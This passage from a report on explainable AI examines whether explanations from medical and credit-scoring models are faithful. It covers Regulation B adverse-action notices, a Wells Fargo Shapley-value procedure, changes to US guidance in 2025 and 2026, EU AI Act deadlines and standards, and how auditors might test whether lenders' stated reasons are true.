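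*To explain or not to explain?* (2022) gives further arguments on this side. Health professionals already rely on information from trustworthy sources without knowing exactly how those sources produced it. They may also mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. For example, if an explanation lists a low blood reading as a factor that raised a patient's predicted risk, a doctor might treat the reading even though it was only a sign of the underlying illness.

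The main reply, like the earlier one about certifying credit models, is that a doctor cannot tell from a model's good average performance whether it is wrong about the patient in front of her. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) argues that doctors should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, so they can evaluate it. Validation can also go out of date or fail to transfer, as it did for the glaucoma networks. A test at a second hospital might show that a model is less accurate there, and a faithful heatmap could help explain why, for example by showing that the model had relied on the hospital's name.

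These replies hold only if the explanations work. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* concedes that all current approaches seem somewhat unsatisfactory. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not help people find spurious correlations. An explanation that does not help doctors recognise individual errors does not fill the gap that validation leaves.

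Researchers would need a trial comparing doctors with and without explanations to find out whether an explanation helps, so Ghassemi's demand for evidence applies to the explanation as well as to the model. If the model is nearly always right, the trial would need very many patients to include enough wrong answers, or researchers would have to insert wrong answers themselves, which they could do safely only with past cases.

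A trial of an AI's accuracy would not settle what doctors owe their patients. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* connects explanations to the doctor's legal liability and to informed choice, in which the doctor and patient exchange information before deciding on treatment. A patient choosing between surgery and waiting may want to know why the AI classified her tumour as dangerous, even if she accepts that it is usually right. A doctor who passed on an unfaithful explanation would give her a false reason for her decision.

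## What proof do lenders, regulators and standards ask for?

A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and those reasons must be true. This duty dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes. Lenders who have to explain their decisions should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know why they were refused can correct mistakes or improve their records. Both purposes require faithful explanations, but Regulation B does not specify how a lender should show that an explanation of a black-box model is faithful.

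### What a credit notice must contain

*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of these rules, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids the lender to leave out any principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against her, the notice must name it even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The rule therefore puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. Under Appendix C to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender also may not simply tick the closest reason on a standard form. For example, a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

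Other parts of the rules are looser. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time. Lenders can also choose how many reasons to give, although the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

When a model and a loan officer both assess an application, the reasons for refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the model's score is neither a pass nor a fail and the officer then refuses the loan, the notice must include reasons from both stages. In that case, even a completely faithful attribution of the model's score would leave out some of the required reasons.

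Lenders may choose their own method of selecting reasons. The CFPB gives two examples, both of which compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose that a bank scores two factors as follows, with more points for safer borrowers:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
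|---|---|---|---|
| Employment record | 12 | 20 | 21 |
| Payment history | 20 | 25 | 35 |

The regulation allows lenders to compare an applicant with people who narrowly passed or with all applicants. Compared with people who narrowly passed, this applicant is 8 points short on employment and 5 on payment history, so employment is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 9 points short on employment and 15 on payment history, so payment history is the main reason.

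A lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either example. This comes close to a measurable criterion, but the CFPB does not say how similar the results must be. The examples also assume that each factor has its own score, as it does on a points-based scorecard. Anyone who has the scorecard and the averages can then check a notice by subtraction. A black box may produce only a total, so someone must first divide that total among the factors, and the accuracy of that division needs checking.

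### A procedure from Wells Fargo

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, Nair and others, proposed a way to do this, and the bank later applied for a patent. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to give each factor a share of the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. Factors not yet added keep their reference values.
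4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The score here is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's predicted probability that the applicant will default. A higher score is worse for the applicant.

Shanklin and colleagues examine two choices in this procedure, one of which is the reference profile. They argue for a reference close to the approval line over an applicant who passed easily, because a notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving her, and should show her where she fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and others illustrate it with a much stronger profile, set at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

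Shanklin and colleagues also cite the CFPB's first example method, which uses applicants at or just above the passing score as the reference group. The second example uses all applicants and is equally acceptable, so the first supports their case less than it appears to. A reference group near the passing score better suits the purpose of the notice, but the regulation does not require one.

The other choice, how to treat factors that act together, is harder to settle. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit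 use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the bank's record of the applicant's credit use is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

Extending the example shows that three reasonable ways of ranking the notices pick three different winners:

| Reasons in the notice | Total of Shapley shares | Total of the effects of correcting each factor alone | Effect of correcting both together |
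|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit history and credit use | 4 | **8** | 4 |
| Late payments and credit use | 5 | 7 | **7** |

The middle column counts the joint effect twice in the second row, a mistake that Shapley values avoid. The last column may be the most useful to an applicant who can correct two things. But if her score is only 3.5 above the approval line, she could get the loan by correcting her credit use alone, so the second and third notices both contain useful information that the first does not.

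Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that the Wells Fargo procedure is unlawful. The regulation requires the actual principal reasons but does not specify how to rank factors that act together. Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone does not always work. If an applicant has missed two payments and one is enough for a refusal, correcting either alone changes nothing, so neither gets any weight. A lender that uses Shapley shares therefore needs a justification beyond their mathematical properties for treating the largest shares as the principal reasons.

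### US guidance since 2025

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular among the 67 documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. Lenders lost a clear official statement that a model's complexity is no excuse, but they still have to give accurate reasons because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B.

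A new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results, whatever the lender intended. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and adds restrictions on special credit programmes. Shanklin and colleagues report that the rule keeps the notice requirement and the ban on deliberately unequal treatment.

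Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use statistical analysis of disparate impact under the act. This change makes notices less useful as a protection against discrimination. A notice about one refusal cannot replace that analysis, because it does not show whether a factor such as length of residence excludes one racial group more than another.

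### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect financial fraud. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to make it transparent enough for the deployer, such as a bank, to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to have the deployer explain, clearly and meaningfully, the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

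Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right to an explanation. Data protection law may already give a refused applicant that right. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must therefore be true, but the ruling did not set a statistical test for whether it is.

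Articles 13 and 86 do not set one either. "Clear and meaningful" describes what an explanation should do for its reader, and a false explanation can be clear. A court might well decide that a false explanation is not meaningful, but it would still need a way to tell whether an explanation was false.

The act's documentation rules come closer to requiring evidence. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires providers to assess the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. Providers must also record the metrics they used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements for high-risk systems, and include signed and dated test reports. Since Article 13 is one of those requirements, a provider could include a faithfulness test. Providers must also explain why the performance metrics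 suit the system, which resembles the justification that Shanklin and colleagues want. But providers choose the metrics, and the documentation rules don't require one that measures the faithfulness of an explanation.

The act as adopted in 2024 also lets providers of credit models assess their own compliance under a procedure called internal control. A bank that buys such a model may therefore receive a declaration of conformity even though no outside body has tested the explanations.

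### When the EU duties apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 13, for credit scoring and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
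| Article 13, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 under the general rule, but probably with little effect before December 2027 |

The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply to it. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk was postponed.

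Under the transitional rules, the act covers a high-risk system put into service before the new starting date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this excludes a credit model already in use today, and could do so indefinitely if the bank doesn't change the design significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Applicants who want an explanation from a private lender before December 2027 probably have a stronger claim under data protection law.

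Article 86 also does not cover all the medical uses discussed earlier. It applies to listed uses, which include emergency patient triage but not diagnostic imaging as such. If a medical device classified a patient's scan, the patient would usually have to rely on other law for an explanation.

### What the standards measure

The EU postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late, according to recital 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Andreas Splittgerber, a lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026), says the AI Act defines outcomes and leaves the details of how to comply to standards.

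According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), these standards will create a presumption of conformity once the EU publishes their references in its Official Journal. A provider that follows a standard is then presumed to meet the duties it covers. Providers will have a strong reason to test faithfulness if the transparency standard requires it, but if it only requires them to describe their explanation method, they could benefit from the presumption without testing whether the explanations are true.

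Existing guidance mostly names accuracy as a property of explanations without setting a required level. NIST's four principles distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, but set no minimum. According to its scope statement, the international specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes explanation methods and gives guidance on which ones suit which objectives. A bank could use it to choose a method but would still have to decide how accurate the method needs to be.

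The FDA scientists' scorecard for medical imaging is more specific about what to measure, but it doesn't set pass marks either. In lending, the CFPB's two example methods provide a benchmark, but the CFPB sets no limit on how far a lender may depart from it.

A single threshold for credit notices, mammograms and chatbots would make little sense, so there is a reasonable case for leaving such numbers out. That reasoning doesn't rule out a threshold for a narrow use. Regulators could specify a reference profile and a treatment of joint effects for credit notices alone.

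### Claims in advertising

A vendor that calls its product explainable or trustworthy is also subject to ordinary consumer protection law. Two US cases from 2024 show the kind of AI claim that an authority can challenge. The Federal Trade Commission acted against IntelliVision, alleging that the company lacked evidence for advertising its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over the very low error rates it had advertised for software that summarises patients' records.

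These cases concerned bias and accuracy, not explanations, and both companies had made claims specific enough to compare with evidence. "Trustworthy" is much vaguer, and a vendor accused of misusing "explainable" could answer that its product does display an explanation. A promise of "the true reasons for every refusal" would be easier to challenge, because an authority could look for refusals with false reasons. Consumer protection law may therefore encourage vendors to keep their claims about explanations vague.

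### Who chooses the test?

Shanklin and colleagues cite research arguing that the ambiguity of post-hoc explanations lets providers select ones that are hard to contest. A provider that also chooses the test has a further advantage. Suppose a worthless explanation has a 10 per cent chance of passing any one faithfulness test. If the provider tries eight independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is

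1 − 0.9⁸ = 57 per cent

With three explanation methods and eight tests for each, the chance of getting at least one favourable result by luck rises to 92 per cent. Real tests overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but a single favourable result still means little unless the provider reports every test it ran.

A provider can also choose a favourable pair without trying many tests. Shanklin and colleagues show that the Wells Fargo procedure always selects the notice that scores highest on this measure:

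faithfulness of a notice = correlation between (fall in the score when some factors take their reference values) and (share of the notice's factors among those replaced)

The correlation is calculated across different groups of replaced factors, weighted to match the Shapley formula. A bank that used this measure to check the procedure would find that every notice was the best available. The result would be correct but would provide no independent evidence, because the measure and the procedure rank notices the same way and the bank could have predicted the result before looking at any applications.

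Independent auditors could remove some of this freedom. They would choose the measures before seeing any results, draw a random sample of notices the bank had sent, and query the same version of the model that made the decisions. They could then establish some errors fairly easily. If a notice gives the age of the applicant's car as a reason, and the score does not change when the auditors vary that age across many files, the reason is almost certainly false. If they find no such error in a sample of 300 notices, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the bank's notices contain one.

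Auditors would have more trouble deciding whether a notice named the principal reasons. Without an agreed rule for whether late payments or credit use should come first in the example above, even independent auditors would be substituting their own choice for the bank's. They also need access to the model, which a vendor may want to protect as a trade secret, and they may be lenient with a bank that pays them and can replace them next year. Their findings apply to the version they tested and may no longer hold after the bank retrains the model.

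A regulator could publish one measure for everyone to use, but vendors would then design explanations to score well on it. Auditors could limit this by keeping their test files secret and adding a check the vendor had not prepared for, such as testing explanations on a copy of the model retrained with a planted feature. Much of this work would be unnecessary for a points-based scorecard, because auditors could recalculate each reason from the applicant's file.
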